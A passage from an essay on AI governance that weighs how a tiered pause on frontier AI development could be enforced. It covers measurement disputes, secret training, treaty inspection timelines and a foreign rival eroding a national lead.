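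A developer could dispute the measurement used to trigger a step. METR estimates Anthropic's acceleration at 1.5 to 2.8, a range that includes both preparatory triggers. A developer would naturally prefer the estimate that includes other companies' models, which is 1.4 and too low to justify even Prepare.

To prevent this, the regulator could fix the data and method before anyone knew the result, as nuclear plants do with their triggers. If a dispute still arose, the higher level could apply for up to 30 days while a panel decided. A mistaken auditor could then slow a company's research for a month, which is a fairly modest harm.

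The dispute could not delay the stop, but there could still be a dispute over where to set the limit, since perplexity scores may be hard to compare between companies. The regulator would have to settle the limit before each training run. After a stop, the argument would be about restarting, and the company would press the assessors hardest then because it would be losing money every day.

A domestic company that broke a pause by training a model in secret would have a lot to hide. One researcher interviewed by Nautilus estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips. He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone.

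The estimate assumes that a defector would have to train a new model with known methods. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers a long international pause in which countries keep accumulating chips and researchers keep discovering methods that nobody is allowed to use. A defector could then adopt all the banned methods at once and, in the worst case, have superintelligence within a week. The time available to catch a defector therefore shrinks as the pause goes on.

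The draft treaty's ordinary procedure would take most of that week. An accused country has five days to explain itself, and after the treaty's executive council calls an inspection, the country has another 24 hours to open the site. Even if the council decided instantly, inspectors would arrive on the sixth day. The treaty therefore also lets countries skip steps in an emergency and use sabotage or a military strike without trying sanctions first. That might deter countries from breaking the treaty, but it could also start a war over a mistaken report.

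A foreign rival that never joined is the simplest case and the hardest to fix. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Prepare would use up almost none of that lead, Restrict would use up some, and a long stop could use up all of it. The government could promise to lift the stop if a rival pulled ahead, but the danger that triggered it would remain, and companies would have a reason to exaggerate what the rival was doing. Without a foreign partner that accepts inspections, the hybrid can prevent a race between companies in one country, but it can maintain a complete stop only for about as long as that country is willing to let its lead shrink.
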